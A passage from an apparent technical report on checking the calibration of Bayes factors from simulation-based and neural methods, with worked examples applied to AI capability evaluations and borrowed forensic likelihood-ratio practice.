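Schad and colleagues stress that a method can pass this check and still give wrong answers for individual data sets. In the example with two attempts at one task and even prior odds, the correct posterior probabilities of H1 are 0.127 after no successes, 0.5 after one and 0.873 after two. If a programming error swapped the hypotheses, no successes would give 0.873 and two successes would give 0.127. These two outcomes are equally common overall, so the average would still be 0.5 and the method would pass the check.

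With even prior odds, the check is equivalent to the balance condition that Delaunoy and colleagues impose when training classifiers, so it also fails to detect exaggerations that cancel each other out.

Modrák, Stroppel and Bürkner (2025), in *Simulation-based validation of Bayes factor computation*, compared this check with two stronger ones. One is a test of calibration, like the blind coverage test for networks. The other is simulation-based calibration in its more common sense, which draws many values of the hypothesis and its unknown quantities from the method's posterior and ranks the true values among these draws on a chosen quantity. If the posterior is correct, every rank is equally likely.

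| Fault in the reported Bayes factors | Average against prior | Calibration | Ranks on a quantity that uses the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted | misses it | finds it | finds it |
| Random noise added to the logarithm | usually misses it | finds it | finds it |
| All multiplied by 7.4 | finds it | finds it | finds it |
| Half of the data ignored | misses it | misses it | finds it |

The case in the last row is the hardest to detect, because a Bayes factor based on half of the data is a correct Bayes factor for that half. Detecting it requires ranks computed from the full data, for example using the likelihood. The true hypothesis and its true parameters tend to fit the full data better than draws from a posterior that ignored some of it, so the true values rank too high too often.

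*Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) reports that this check needs only a handful of simulations to detect a method that ignores all the data. The discrepancy was still small after 1,000 simulations when the method ignored just one of 20 observations.

An evaluator without a likelihood can get some of the same protection by checking calibration separately for different kinds of results. Suppose a method for the two-attempt example uses only whether the model succeeded at least once. It then gives H1 a 69% probability after either one success or two, which is correct across all those cases combined. However, H1 is true in 50% of evaluations with exactly one success and 87% of those with two. Modrák and colleagues found a fault of this kind in a simulated t-test by separating data sets with high and low variation. The evaluator has to select from the simulations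 of both hypotheses together, because discarding and replacing unsuitable data sets within each hypothesis separately distorts the prior odds and makes a correct method look wrong.

When a method failed a check, Modrák and colleagues most often found that the calculation was correct but the simulation code did not match the models. They advise against simply rescaling the probabilities until they pass the check, because the rescaling may not work beyond the simulations used to choose it.

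### When bridge sampling can be trusted

In *How accurate are Bayes factor-based null hypothesis tests?*, Schad and Modrák (2024) tested bridge sampling with the average check and the calibration check for three common experimental designs. The software sometimes warned of problems estimating a marginal likelihood.

| Design | Simulated data sets | Share with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 10 people, four conditions | 600 | 20% |
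| 42 people, 16 items, two conditions | 200 | 3% |
| 16 people, eight items, four conditions | 600 | 37% |

Estimates that came without a warning were mostly accurate. One comparison in the third design gave unclear results with 200 simulations, but looked accurate when Schad and Modrák repeated it with 1,000. Estimates that came with a warning were noisy and poorly calibrated. Increasing the posterior draws from 10,000 to 40,000 per run reduced the share of estimates with warnings in that comparison only from 37% to 32.5%.

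When the prior probability of an effect was 20%, the estimates with warnings gave an average posterior probability that was too high, and when it was 80%, the average was too low, because noise in the marginal likelihoods pulled it towards 50%. In the first design, where the prior was 50%, the average check therefore found no clear bias even in estimates with warnings, although the calibration check showed a problem. An evaluator who uses the average check should also run it with unequal priors.

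These warnings are useful because they depend only on the data and the calculation, so an analyst can see them without knowing which hypothesis is true. A standard classifier gives no such warning and returns a Bayes factor for any input. Training several networks and checking whether they disagree, as Jeffrey and Wandelt did, is a partial substitute.

### How many simulations a strong claim needs

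These checks provide little information about Bayes factors far larger than the number of simulations. If the method is calibrated, the 1/*K* limit means that 10,000 simulated evaluations under H0 will contain, on average, at most ten Bayes factors of 1,000 or more.

| Reported factor for H1 | Most reports this high to expect in 10,000 simulations of H0 | Fewest simulations of H0 that could confirm the limit |
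|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1,000 | 29 |
| 100 or more | 100 | 299 |
| 1,000 or more | 10 | 2,995 |
| 10,000 or more | 1 | 29,956 |
| 1,000,000 or more | 0.01 | about 3 million |

The last column gives the number of simulations to run, using the same calculation as for a red-team run with no harmful outputs. If none of them produces such a report, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1/*K*. If even one does, confirming that limit takes more simulations.

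Suppose that half of all evaluations under H1 show a pattern for which the correct Bayes factor is 1,000, but the method reports 100,000. The pattern then appears in 0.05% of evaluations under H0. In 10,000 simulations under H0, it would appear about five times, far more often than if the correct factor were 100,000. In 1,000 simulations, there is a 61% chance that it would never appear, and the evaluator would then miss the hundredfold exaggeration.

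The factor of 10,400 against the basic diffusion model has not been tested in this way. Elsemüller and colleagues validated that network on 2,000 simulated data sets per model. That is too few to check a factor this large, because if the basic model were true, a calibrated method would report one in at most 1 of every 10,400 data sets on average. The small calibration errors in their two-model tests don't show that such large factors are accurate either. Those tests used 15 bins, and the top bin contains every probability above 0.933, so it groups a factor of 14 with a factor of a million.

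Checking that the Bayes factor for H1 averages 1 under H0 does not avoid the problem, because the average depends on rare, very large values. Modrák and colleagues give an example in which a single measurement follows a bell curve under each hypothesis, with the two centres *μ* standard deviations apart. The variance of the Bayes factor is then *e*<sup>*μ*²</sup> − 1. Reducing the standard error of the average to 0.1 would take more than 5,000 simulations at *μ* = 2 and almost 900 million at *μ* = 4. At *μ* = 4, most runs of 1,000 simulations would give an average well below 1 even if every Bayes factor were exact.

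*Optimality of the Half-Order Exponent in the Turing-Good Identities for Bayes Factors* offers a more stable check based on square roots:

$$\mathbb{E}_{H_0}\big[\sqrt{B}\,\big]=\mathbb{E}_{H_1}\big[1/\sqrt{B}\,\big]$$

Both sides equal 0.776 in the two-attempt example, and the variance of each quantity is always below 1. But the square root keeps the variance low by reducing the influence of the largest factors, so the check is not very sensitive to errors in them.

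Barsode proposes finding how often each Bayes factor occurs under each hypothesis, then plotting the ratio of the two frequencies against the Bayes factor. If the method is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. An evaluator could also use the plot to see which Bayes factors occur in too few simulations to test.

Running many simulations is less of an obstacle for a network than for bridge sampling. Bridge sampling took about 90 seconds per data set in the simpler of Elsemüller and colleagues' tests, so 10,000 data sets would take about ten days. Their trained network processed 100 data sets in 0.0004 seconds, which leaves the time needed to simulate them. Modrák and colleagues recommend at least several hundred simulations, and thousands where precision matters.

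Many decisions do not require checking extreme values. The developer in the earlier example needed only a factor below 0.09 to leave safeguards off. When H1 is true, a calibrated method reports a factor that low in at most 9% of evaluations, so 1,000 simulations under H1 would be enough to detect a method that reports one much more often. If the simulations have tested the method only down to 1/1,000, an evaluator who gets a factor of one in a million could report it as "below 1/1,000" without changing the developer's decision.

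## Data that none of the simulators would produce

The calibration checks that psychologists and astronomers use take all their test cases from the simulators, so they don't test how the method handles a real evaluation produced by some other process. Kelly, Warne and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, contrast this with ordinary machine learning, where developers test a network on real data it has not seen. In simulation-based inference, the held-out data come from the same simulator as the training data, so a low error confirms only that the network works on simulated data.

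Misspecification, a mismatch between the simulators and the real process, is a particular danger for Bayes factors because a Bayes factor can strongly favour one hypothesis even when both describe the data badly. *BayesFlow 2* (Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues, 2026), a guide to software for simulation-based inference, notes that a classifier's probabilities are based on the assumption that the true explanation is among the candidates.

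### Fifty-two successes in a hundred

Suppose an AI model makes 100 independent attempts at similar tasks. It succeeds on 10% of attempts under H0 and on 90% under H1. The evaluator observes 52 successes. The number of ways to arrange the successes is the same under both hypotheses, so it cancels:

$$B=\frac{0.9^{52}\times0.1^{48}}{0.1^{52}\times0.9^{48}}=9^{52-48}=9^4=6{,}561$$

The Bayes factor overwhelmingly favors H1 over H0, but both hypotheses fit the data very badly. The probability of exactly 52 successes is about 4 × 10<sup>−22</sup> under H1 and 6 × 10<sup>−26</sup> under H0. A model with a 50% success rate would produce this result 7.4% of the time, which is about 190 quintillion times the probability under H1.

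The factor also changes enormously with small differences in the score:

| Successes in 100 attempts | Bayes factor for H1 |
|---|---|
| 48 | 1/6,561 |
| 50 | 1 |
| 52 | 6,561 |
| 55 | about 3.5 billion |

A model that succeeds half the time would get 52 or more successes in 38% of evaluations, and 48 or fewer in another 38%. An evaluator would therefore report a Bayes factor of at least 6,561 for one hypothesis or the other in about three quarters of evaluations. Under the 1/*K* limit, models from H0 produce such a report for H1 in at most one of every 6,561 evaluations. The limit does not apply to this model because it belongs to neither hypothesis.

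More attempts make the problem worse. If the true success rate is *r*, each attempt adds (2*r* − 1) log 9 to the log Bayes factor on average. At a rate of 52%, a thousand attempts would typically give a factor of about 10<sup>38</sup>. More generally, Kelly and colleagues describe how Bayesian estimates of *θ* under a wrong model settle, as data accumulate, on the value whose predictions are closest to the real process, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the example, this divergence is 0.47 per attempt for H1 and 0.56 for H0. The log Bayes factor grows on average by the difference with each attempt, although H1 never becomes a good description.

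Here the evaluator could solve the problem by widening the hypotheses. If H1 covers all rates from 50% to 100% and H0 all rates from 0% to 50%, with equal weight within each range, the same 52 successes give a Bayes factor of 1.9. But other mismatches would remain. Suppose the first 52 attempts all succeeded and the last 48 all failed, perhaps because a tool broke. The factor would still be 1.9, though no constant success rate would plausibly produce that sequence.

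### When the estimate is not the exact value

Although both explanations are bad, the factor of 6,561 compares them correctly. A neural network might not produce the correct factor. Kühmichel and colleagues point out that a conventional sampling algorithm, once it has converged, gives the Bayes' rule answer for the assumed model, however wrong that model is. A network that receives data unlike its training set can give a different answer, which depends on its training set and design and may not correspond to any Bayesian calculation.

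In the example, a million simulated evaluations under each hypothesis would probably include no totals from 30 to 70. A classifier that switches from favoring H0 to favoring H1 at a total of 40 would fit these simulations as well as one that switches at 60, and both could pass the same coverage test. After 52 successes, the first could output strong evidence for H1 and the second strong evidence for H0. Training several networks would reveal the problem only if they happened to switch on different sides of 52.

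ABC can also give a misleading answer. An evaluator who keeps roughly the nearest 1% of simulations would accept totals from 21 to 83 and get a Bayes factor of about 25 for H1. The evaluator could spot the problem from the tolerance of 31 successes, because for an ordinary total such as 10, the nearest 1% would match exactly. Kelly and colleagues describe a related diagnostic, which tracks how the share of accepted simulations falls as the tolerance shrinks.

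### Four approaches on unfamiliar data

Kucharský, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency*, studied how far neural estimates drift on data that the simulators would not produce. They compared four approaches:

| Approach | What the networks learn | Needs a usable likelihood? |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior network | Probability of *θ* given the data | Yes |
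| Posterior and likelihood networks | The same, plus the probability of the data given *θ* | No |
| Density network | Marginal likelihood of the data | No |
| Classifier | Probability of each hypothesis given the data | No |

The two approaches with a posterior network calculate the marginal likelihood as the likelihood times the prior, divided by the posterior. Ruli used the same rearrangement of Bayes' rule for ABC.

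In the first of two synthetic case studies, Kucharský and colleagues estimated the marginal likelihood of normally distributed data under a single model, so the classifier approach did not apply. The other three approaches were accurate on data similar to their training sets, but their errors grew as the data became less similar.

The second study compared all four approaches on deciding whether two sets of measurements had the same average. They all estimated the Bayes factor fairly well on familiar data. Kucharský and colleagues then shifted the two averages in opposite directions, beyond what either hypothesis would normally produce. The classifier and the density network no longer came close to the exact Bayes factor, but the approaches with a posterior network did much better.

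The two remaining studies used real data, with bridge sampling as the reference. One tested whether 17 people changed how much evidence they required before deciding if a string of letters was a word, depending on whether they had to be fast or accurate. The classifier and density network performed no better than chance on this problem even with simulated data, so Kucharský and colleagues used only the approaches with a posterior network. They did the same in the other study, which compared four models for forecasting air passenger numbers from 15 European countries to the United States.

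Kucharský and colleagues recommend these approaches over direct classification, but their evidence about unfamiliar data comes from one synthetic problem. Their classifier also failed on simulated reaction times, but that was because it had not learned the task. The classifier was small and trained on about 100,000 simulations with the cross-entropy loss, whereas Jeffrey and Wandelt used a million simulations and a loss designed for large Bayes factors. Better training might have made the classifier more accurate on familiar data, but it would not have determined what the classifier should output where it had no training examples.

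### Self-consistency training

Kucharský and colleagues also tested a way to train on real data without knowing the right answers. The marginal likelihood doesn't depend on *θ*, so multiplying the likelihood by the prior and dividing by the posterior must give the same result for every value of *θ*. If the result varies with *θ*, at least one of the estimates is wrong.

The earlier example with two attempts at one task shows how this works. Under H1, the success rate is 60% or 90%, with equal prior weight. After two successes, the correct posterior probabilities are 0.308 and 0.692, and both rates give a marginal likelihood of 0.585:

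$$\frac{0.36\times0.5}{0.308}\approx\frac{0.81\times0.5}{0.692}\approx0.585$$

If a network instead reports a probability of 0.5 for each rate, the two calculations give 0.36 and 0.81. This disagreement reveals the error even when nobody knows the model's true success rate.

Self-consistency training penalises the variance of the log marginal likelihood across values of *θ*. *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* (Mishra, Habermann and colleagues, 2025) proves that only the exact posterior minimises such a penalty when the likelihood is known. In a test with ten unknown averages, adding as few as four unlabelled data sets to 1,024 labelled simulations clearly improved the estimates on unfamiliar data.

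Kucharský and colleagues found that the self-consistency penalty made estimates much more accurate when the likelihood was known. In the first synthetic study, they trained the posterior network on simulations with averages near 0 and applied the penalty to 32 data sets with averages near 5. The estimates became almost exact for data with an average of 5 and had only a small error for data with an average of 8. In both studies of real data, estimates that had been far from the bridge sampling results matched them closely once the penalty covered all the real data sets. When the penalty covered only some of the people or countries, the estimates for the others improved but were less accurate.

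The gains were much less reliable when a network also had to estimate the likelihood. Self-consistency training helped in the synthetic comparison of averages but made no apparent difference for the reaction times. Mishra and colleagues explain that the guarantee disappears because the calculations can agree perfectly even when both networks are wrong. In the two-attempt example, this happens if one network outputs the prior, 0.5 for each rate, and another outputs the same likelihood for both rates.

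This is a serious limitation for AI evaluation, because evaluators use simulation when they have no usable likelihood. If they had one, they could use bridge sampling instead, and the network's main benefit would be speed. Self-consistency training also corrects only the estimate, not the hypotheses, so a perfectly trained network would still output a Bayes factor of 6,561 for 52 successes in 100.

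### Detecting unfamiliar results

An evaluator can check whether a real result resembles the simulated ones before calculating a Bayes factor. Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, use the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between two distributions. It depends on a kernel, *k*, which scores the similarity of two results. In the version used here, the score is 1 for identical results and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If *x* and *x*′ are real results and *y* and *y*′ are simulated ones, then

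$$\text{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

The discrepancy is large when real results resemble each other and simulated results resemble each other, but the two groups do not match.

In the example, suppose the evaluator measures the similarity of two totals *a* and *b* as exp(−(*a* − *b*)²/200) and simulates equal numbers of evaluations under H0 and H1. A total of 12 gives a squared discrepancy of about 0.52, and a total of 52 gives 1.46. At least 95% of simulated evaluations give 0.65 or less, so an alarm set at 0.65 would flag the 52 successes.

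Schmitt and colleagues apply the measure to summary statistics that a network has learned from the data. In one experiment, they simulated reaction times and replaced 10% of them with fast guesses, slow responses or both. They then measured how far the network's posterior was from one calculated by a conventional method.

| Contamination | Discrepancy in summaries | Error in posterior |
|---|---|---|
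| None | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Slow responses | 1.18 | 0.55 |
| Fast and slow | 2.33 | 1.90 |
| Fast guesses | 2.68 | 2.66 |

The discrepancy rose with the error, which is useful because an evaluator can calculate the discrepancy without knowing the right answer. However, these experiments measured errors in estimates of *θ*, not in Bayes factors.

The check can miss problems if the summaries are too crude. Two summaries were enough to estimate two averages but did not reveal that the simulator had the wrong amount of noise, whereas four did. Using four also made the estimates more sensitive to the mismatch, so Schmitt and colleagues suggest that the best number depends on whether detection or robustness matters more.

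A single data set also gives the test less power. Schmitt and colleagues took an epidemic model of COVID-19 in Germany and left out one of three components at a time. The test detected the omission between 63% and 99.8% of the time from one time series, depending on the component, and almost always from five. An evaluator usually has one new AI model, whose attempts together form a single data set.

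### Galaxies that the simulations cannot explain

Zhou, Radev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Simulations and Observations*, combined detection with model comparison. They asked which of six simulations of galaxy formation produced the most realistic images. They trained one network to summarise real galaxy images, then trained classifiers to recognise which simulation had produced an image. Before comparing the simulations, they set aside the real images that looked unlike any simulation's output, which were 29%, 45% or 58% of the total, depending on the classifier.

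All three classifiers ranked the same simulation highest on the remaining images, one that left out the effects of active black holes at galaxies' centres. Zhou and colleagues stress that this ranking is only relative, and conclude that all six simulations were misspecified and could explain only part of the observations. Some of the mismatch may be due more to limited coverage than to wrong physics, because the simulated galaxies were all at the same distance, while the real ones were at many distances.

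Unlike the maximum mean discrepancy, their detection method flags an image when the classifier spreads its probability across several simulations. Most of the images it removed were difficult to assign to either of two simulations. But ambiguity is a poor indicator of whether data are unfamiliar. With even prior odds, the exact probability of H1 after 52 successes in 100 is 0.9998, so this score would classify the result as familiar. It would give its strongest warning for one success in the two-attempt example, which happens in a third of simulated evaluations.

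Discarding unfamiliar data is also harder to justify for an AI model than for galaxies. Zhou and colleagues had tens of thousands of test images and wanted to rank simulations, whereas an evaluator has to judge one model. Discarding that model's unfamiliar attempts could remove the only signs of a new ability. The evaluator would also have to apply the same selection to the simulated data for the Bayes factor to remain valid.

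### A new AI model

New AI models resemble earlier ones in some respects. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) tested whether benchmark scores from earlier models could predict those of 27 newly released ones. The median error was 15.57% when one of a new model's scores was known and 5.02% when ten were known, although part of that fall is automatic because the calculation counts known scores as having zero error. These results are encouraging for building simulators from past results, but a small median error is compatible with a few very large errors, and a dangerous capability might appear in those cases.

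Both kinds of surprise occurred in the 2026 evaluations. AISI saw models do original security research that it had not seen in its earlier cyber ranges, and Claude Mythos 5 lost marks on a virology task because its answers were shorter than its predecessors'. Simulators based only on earlier models' records could easily have omitted both behaviors.

An evaluator needs task-by-task results to notice such changes. Suppose the simulators assume that models solve easy tasks more often than hard ones, and a new model solves mostly the hard ones. Its total score could look ordinary even though the relation between difficulty and success is reversed. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) describes how factor analysis of individual test questions can help show whether a benchmark measures the intended ability or reflects formatting quirks and leaked answers.

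These checks can't detect a mismatch if the data still look like something one of the simulators would produce. If leaked solutions let a below-threshold model succeed 90 times in 100, its result looks like one from H1, so the check passes and the Bayes factor of 9<sup>80</sup> wrongly favors H1. Poor elicitation could cause the opposite error by making a capable model succeed only 10 times. Testing for leaks and improving elicitation are therefore still necessary when a check passes.

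### After a failed check

When the check fails, the evaluator should report that neither simulator explains the result, and should not convert the Bayes factor into a probability that the model is above the threshold. The report should give the observed summaries, the range of each in the simulations, and the size of the discrepancy. If it includes the Bayes factor, it should say that the factor compares two poor explanations.

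From the 52 successes, the evaluator can still estimate the success rate, with a 95% interval from about 42% to 62%. That interval assumes independent attempts with a constant success rate, but not that the rate is either 10% or 90%. *Robust Simulation Based Inference* (Tomaselli, Ventura and Wasserman, 2025) presents a more general version of this approach. The method estimates the parameter value that brings the simulator closest to the real process, with confidence sets that remain valid even if the simulator is wrong.

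Sometimes the evaluator can remove the unfamiliar feature. Kelly and colleagues recommend summary statistics that keep what matters for the question and ignore irrelevant mismatches. If a model's answers are unusually long but its pattern of successes is familiar, the evaluator could drop answer length and recalculate. But the evaluator needs a reason to consider length irrelevant beyond the convenience of the new result.

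Kühmichel and colleagues suggest another remedy, which is to include corrupted data in the simulations. Suppose each hypothesis allows a 1% chance that something unexpected happens, in which case every total from 0 to 100 is equally likely:

$$p_{\text{new}}(x\mid H)=0.99\,p(x\mid H)+0.01\times\frac{1}{101}$$

With 52 successes, the second term makes up almost all of the probability under both hypotheses, so the Bayes factor falls from 6,561 to 1. With 90 successes, it falls from 9<sup>80</sup> to about 1,320, which is still strong evidence for H1. These results assume that surprises are equally likely under both hypotheses. If they were twice as likely under H1, the Bayes factor for 52 successes would be 2.

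An evaluator who builds this allowance in beforehand can use the resulting factor directly. The developer in the earlier example, who needed a factor below 0.09 to leave safeguards off, would keep them on if the factor were 1. Adding a new explanation afterwards is riskier. A hypothesized 50% success rate fits the 52 successes very well because the evaluator chose it after seeing them, so it needs testing on new attempts. The evaluator would also have to decide whether a model that succeeds half the time is above the capability threshold, which requires evidence from outside the test, such as reference models with similar scores.

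## Forensic comparison scores turned into likelihood ratios

An evaluator with enough real cases where the truth is known doesn't need a simulator. Forensic scientists use such cases to interpret scores from software that compares, for example, a recording of an unknown caller with one of a suspect. The scores often come from a neural network whose workings nobody can follow. The scientists look at how often such scores arise when two recordings come from the same speaker and how often they arise when the speakers are different. They call the ratio of these two frequencies a likelihood ratio. It serves as a Bayes factor, with "same speaker" as H1 and "different speakers" as H0.

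### Fitting the mapping

Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues (2021), in *Consensus on validation of forensic voice comparison*, recommend a procedure that amounts to the following:

1. Define the relevant population, meaning the people the unknown speaker could have been if not the suspect.
2. Collect recordings from that population under the conditions of the case, such as the same background noise and phone line.
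3. Run the software on same-speaker pairs and different-speaker pairs, and record the scores.
4. Fit a mapping from scores to likelihood ratios.
5. Test the mapping on speakers who played no part in fitting it.
6. If the mapping passes, apply it to the recordings in the case.

The usual mapping is logistic regression, which makes the logarithm of the ratio *R* a straight-line function of the score *s*:

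$$\log R=\alpha+\beta s$$

The fit gives the two groups of pairs equal total weight. The straight line is exactly right if both groups of scores follow bell curves with the same spread. Suppose same-speaker scores average 3, different-speaker scores average 1, and both have a standard deviation of 1. Then log *R* = 2(*s* − 2), so a score of 3 favours the same speaker by 7.4 to 1 and a score of 2 favours neither hypothesis. The log ratios average 2 for same-speaker pairs and −2 for different-speaker pairs, with a variance of 4. Noé and colleagues prove that when calibrated log ratios follow a bell curve, the two groups always have opposite averages and a variance twice the size of the average. An analyst can use this pattern as a quick check of calibration.

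Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means weaker evidence for the same source. Morrison (2016), in *Calculation of forensic likelihood ratios*, works through a small case. Sort seven scores from lowest to highest, and write 1 for each same-source pair and 0 for each different-source pair:

| | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted labels | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
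| After averaging | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |

The fifth label is out of order, so the algorithm averages it with its neighbours until the sequence no longer falls. The average is 0.67, which means odds of 2 to 1 that a pair is same-source. Dividing these odds by the 4 to 3 ratio of same-source to different-source pairs gives a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The two highest scores get an infinite ratio and the two lowest get zero, but seven cases are too few to justify such extreme values.

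### The cost of a misleading ratio

Forensic scientists usually measure a method's performance by its log-likelihood-ratio cost, C<sub>llr</sub>. If the test set has *N*<sub>1</sub> same-source pairs with ratios *R<sub>i</sub>* and *N*<sub>0</sub> different-source pairs with ratios *R<sub>j</sub>*, then

$$C_{llr}=\frac12\left[\frac1{N_1}\sum_{i}\log_2\!\left(1+\frac1{R_i}\right)+\frac1{N_0}\sum_{j}\log_2(1+R_j)\right]$$

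This is the cross-entropy loss used to train classifiers, measured in bits and with equal weight on the two hypotheses. A method that gives a ratio of 1 for every pair has a loss of log<sub>2</sub> 2 = 1 on each, so its C<sub>llr</sub> is exactly 1. A ratio of 100 has a loss of 0.014 if it favours the true hypothesis and 6.7 if it favours the false one. A misleading ratio of 2 has a loss of only 1.6.

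van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues (2024), in *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science*, explain how to split the cost in two. The analyst applies isotonic regression to the test results themselves, which gives the best ratios obtainable without changing their order. The cost that remains is the discrimination loss, and the amount removed is the calibration loss.

In the example with two attempts at one task, the exact Bayes factors have an expected C<sub>llr</sub> of 0.70, all of it discrimination loss. A method that reports 99 to 1 where the correct factor is 6.88 has the same discrimination loss, because it ranks the results equally well, but its total C<sub>llr</sub> is 0.90, and the increase of about 0.2 is calibration loss.

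Morrison and colleagues argue that the only logical pass mark for C<sub>llr</sub> is 1, because any calibrated method below it gives useful information. But the 99-to-1 method would also pass, even though it overstates the evidence more than fourteenfold. The consensus therefore also calls for a Tippett plot, which shows the cumulative distribution of the ratios under each hypothesis and can reveal ratios that are consistently too high or too extreme. If the results look miscalibrated, the practitioner should not analyse the case.

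The plot also shows how large a ratio the validation can support. If the validation produced ratios between 1/1,000 and 100, a ratio of 10,000 in the case would be suspicious. It would probably result from a mistake, such as using test recordings that do not represent the unknown speaker's population.

### Voices and glass

Weber, Enzinger and colleagues (2022), in *Validations of an alpha version of the E3 Forensic Speech Science System*, tested voice-comparison software under the conditions of a real case involving women who spoke Australian English. Its neural network was trained on about a million recordings of some 6,000 people. The team first tested the software on men's voices, so that they could fix any problems without tuning it to the final test, and found nothing that needed changing.

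| Speakers | Same-speaker comparisons | Different-speaker comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 78 | 6,006 |
| Women | 108 | 11,556 |

On a separate benchmark, the software matched the best published result. There are so many different-speaker comparisons because researchers can pair each speaker with many others. These comparisons are not independent, since one unusual voice affects every comparison that includes it. Garton, Ommen and Carriquiry (2020), in *Score-based likelihood ratios to evaluate forensic pattern evidence*, warn that estimates from such overlapping pairs need further assumptions.

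Glass fragments give much stronger evidence. *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science* (2026) trained a neural network on measurements of the glass instead of a similarity score. The median of 21 training runs had a C<sub>llr</sub> of 0.0225, including a calibration loss of 0.007. However, once the prior odds of a common source fell to about 1 in 1,000, the method did worse than always reporting a likelihood ratio of 1. At such odds nearly all pairs come from different sources, so a few ratios that are too high can outweigh everything the method gets right. An evaluator who considers a dangerous capability very unlikely should check performance at similarly low prior odds, since C<sub>llr</sub> assumes even odds.

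C<sub>llr</sub> values are hard to compare between studies. Van Lierop and colleagues reviewed 136 publications, 80 of which reported C<sub>llr</sub>. In speaker recognition alone, the values ranged from 0.0002 to 0.98. The reviewers found no clear patterns, partly because each study used its own data, and called for shared public test sets.

### Standards and the words for a ratio

The current international standard, ISO's *Forensic sciences* (2025), covers the interpretation of evidence in every forensic discipline, whether the opinion comes from human judgment or a statistical model. According to *Best practice for forensic anthropology reporting*, a statement by a European professional society, the standard presents the likelihood-ratio framework as the logically correct method.

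Many experts report the strength of evidence in words instead of numbers. *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* found that measured likelihood ratios were modest compared with the phrases that organisations attach to them, and that no published validation supported those phrases. Scales also differ in how they label the same values. One scale for Bayes factors calls values between 30 and 100 "very strong" evidence, while a forensic scale that Garton and colleagues use calls them moderate.

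Researchers can also use cases where the truth is known to convert an expert's verdict into a likelihood ratio. Morrison (2025) describes the method in a commentary on two proposals for firearms evidence. Examiners judge test items of known origin on a scale from "identification" to "elimination", and a statistical model then estimates a likelihood ratio for each possible verdict. AI evaluators could do the same for verdicts such as "below the threshold" if they had enough cases where the truth was known.

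### What a comparison score leaves out

Neumann and Ausdemore (2019), in *Defence Against the Modern Arts*, argue that none of the score-based methods proposed so far is a suitable substitute for the Bayes factor, mainly because a similarity score ignores how rare the shared features are. A match between a suspect's blood type and blood at a crime scene is much stronger evidence if the type is AB negative, which fewer than 1% of people have, than if it is O positive, which about 40% have.

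For example, suppose a population has five blood types, with shares of 40%, 30%, 20%, 9% and 1%. Two random people match 29.8% of the time, so a method that uses only "match" or "no match" gives every match a likelihood ratio of 1/0.298, or 3.4. The correct ratio is 100 for the rarest type and 2.5 for the most common, so the method's ratio is a third too high for an innocent suspect with the most common type.

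Some methods are meant to fix this by building the score distributions around the particular suspect. Neumann and Ausdemore show that these methods can give contradictory results. With two suspects, the same trace can favour either one, depending on whose sample the analyst uses as the reference point.

Morrison measured the errors in a simulated population where the true likelihood ratios were known. The test used two simulated suspects, one typical of the population and one less typical, and 100 random samples of data.

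| Method | Median error in log<sub>10</sub> ratio | Equivalent factor |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling the measurements directly | 0.050 | 1.1 |
| Difference between the two items only | 0.192 | 1.6 |
| Similarity and typicality, with logistic regression | 0.124 | 1.3 |
| Similarity and typicality, with a separate bell curve for each group | 0.552 | 3.6 |

A score that accounted for typicality (how common the features are in the population) did better than one based only on the difference, provided the mapping was suitable. The separate bell curves did worst because they fitted the scores badly. With them, above a certain point, a higher score counted as weaker evidence for a common source.

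Garton and colleagues accept that the two ratios can differ enormously. In their simplest example, the full evidence gives a ratio 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> times larger than the score does for one extreme pair of measurements. Their reply is that such gaps are rarely harmful. Write *R<sub>s</sub>* for the ratio based on the score and *R* for the ratio based on all the evidence. If the same-source hypothesis is true, then for any *a* above 1,

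$$P\!\left(R\ge \frac{R_s}{a}\;\middle|\;s,\text{same source}\right)\ge 1-\frac1a$$

This follows in the same way as the 1/*K* limit, because *R<sub>s</sub>*/*R* averages at most 1 among same-source cases with a given score. So if the score gives a likelihood ratio of 1,000, the full evidence would give at least 100 in 90% of those cases.

This bound applies only when the sources are the same, so it doesn't protect an innocent suspect who happens to get a high score. Garton and colleagues answer that validation can show how rare such scores are. In their simulations, the two ratios fell in the same band of a verbal scale between 69% and 99% of the time. They conclude that scores tend to understate the evidence, which is expected because a summary discards information.

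The two sides are partly answering different questions. A calibrated score ratio is correct for someone who knows only the score, but it can be seriously misleading about a suspect with unusual features. The voice-comparison consensus, which Neumann later co-wrote, takes a middle position by allowing only scores that reflect both similarity and typicality.

### Ten reference models on each side

AI evaluators could apply the same method by replacing known speakers with reference models. They would run the evaluation on models known to have the capability and models known to lack it, fit a mapping from scores to Bayes factors, and apply it to a new model's score. Scores from real models would reflect the shortcuts, wasted attempts and formatting errors that a simulator might omit.

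The main difficulty is having too few reference models. Suppose an evaluator has ten capable and ten incapable models and fixes a cut-off score in advance. All the capable models score above it and all the incapable ones score below it. Isotonic regression would then give a new model with a high score an infinite Bayes factor. Logistic regression would have no finite solution, because a steeper curve always fits perfectly separated scores better.

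Laplace's rule gives a more reasonable answer. If all shares from 0 to 100% are equally plausible beforehand, and *k* out of *n* models score above the cut-off, the probability that the next one will is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). That is 11/12 for a capable model and 1/12 for an incapable one, so a high score gives

$$B=\frac{11/12}{1/12}=11$$

A low score favours H0 by the same 11 to 1, a factor of about 0.091. The developer in the earlier example needed a factor below 0.09 to leave safeguards off, so even perfect separation of twenty models would not quite be enough. If one incapable model scored above the cut-off, the factor for a high score would halve to 5.5.

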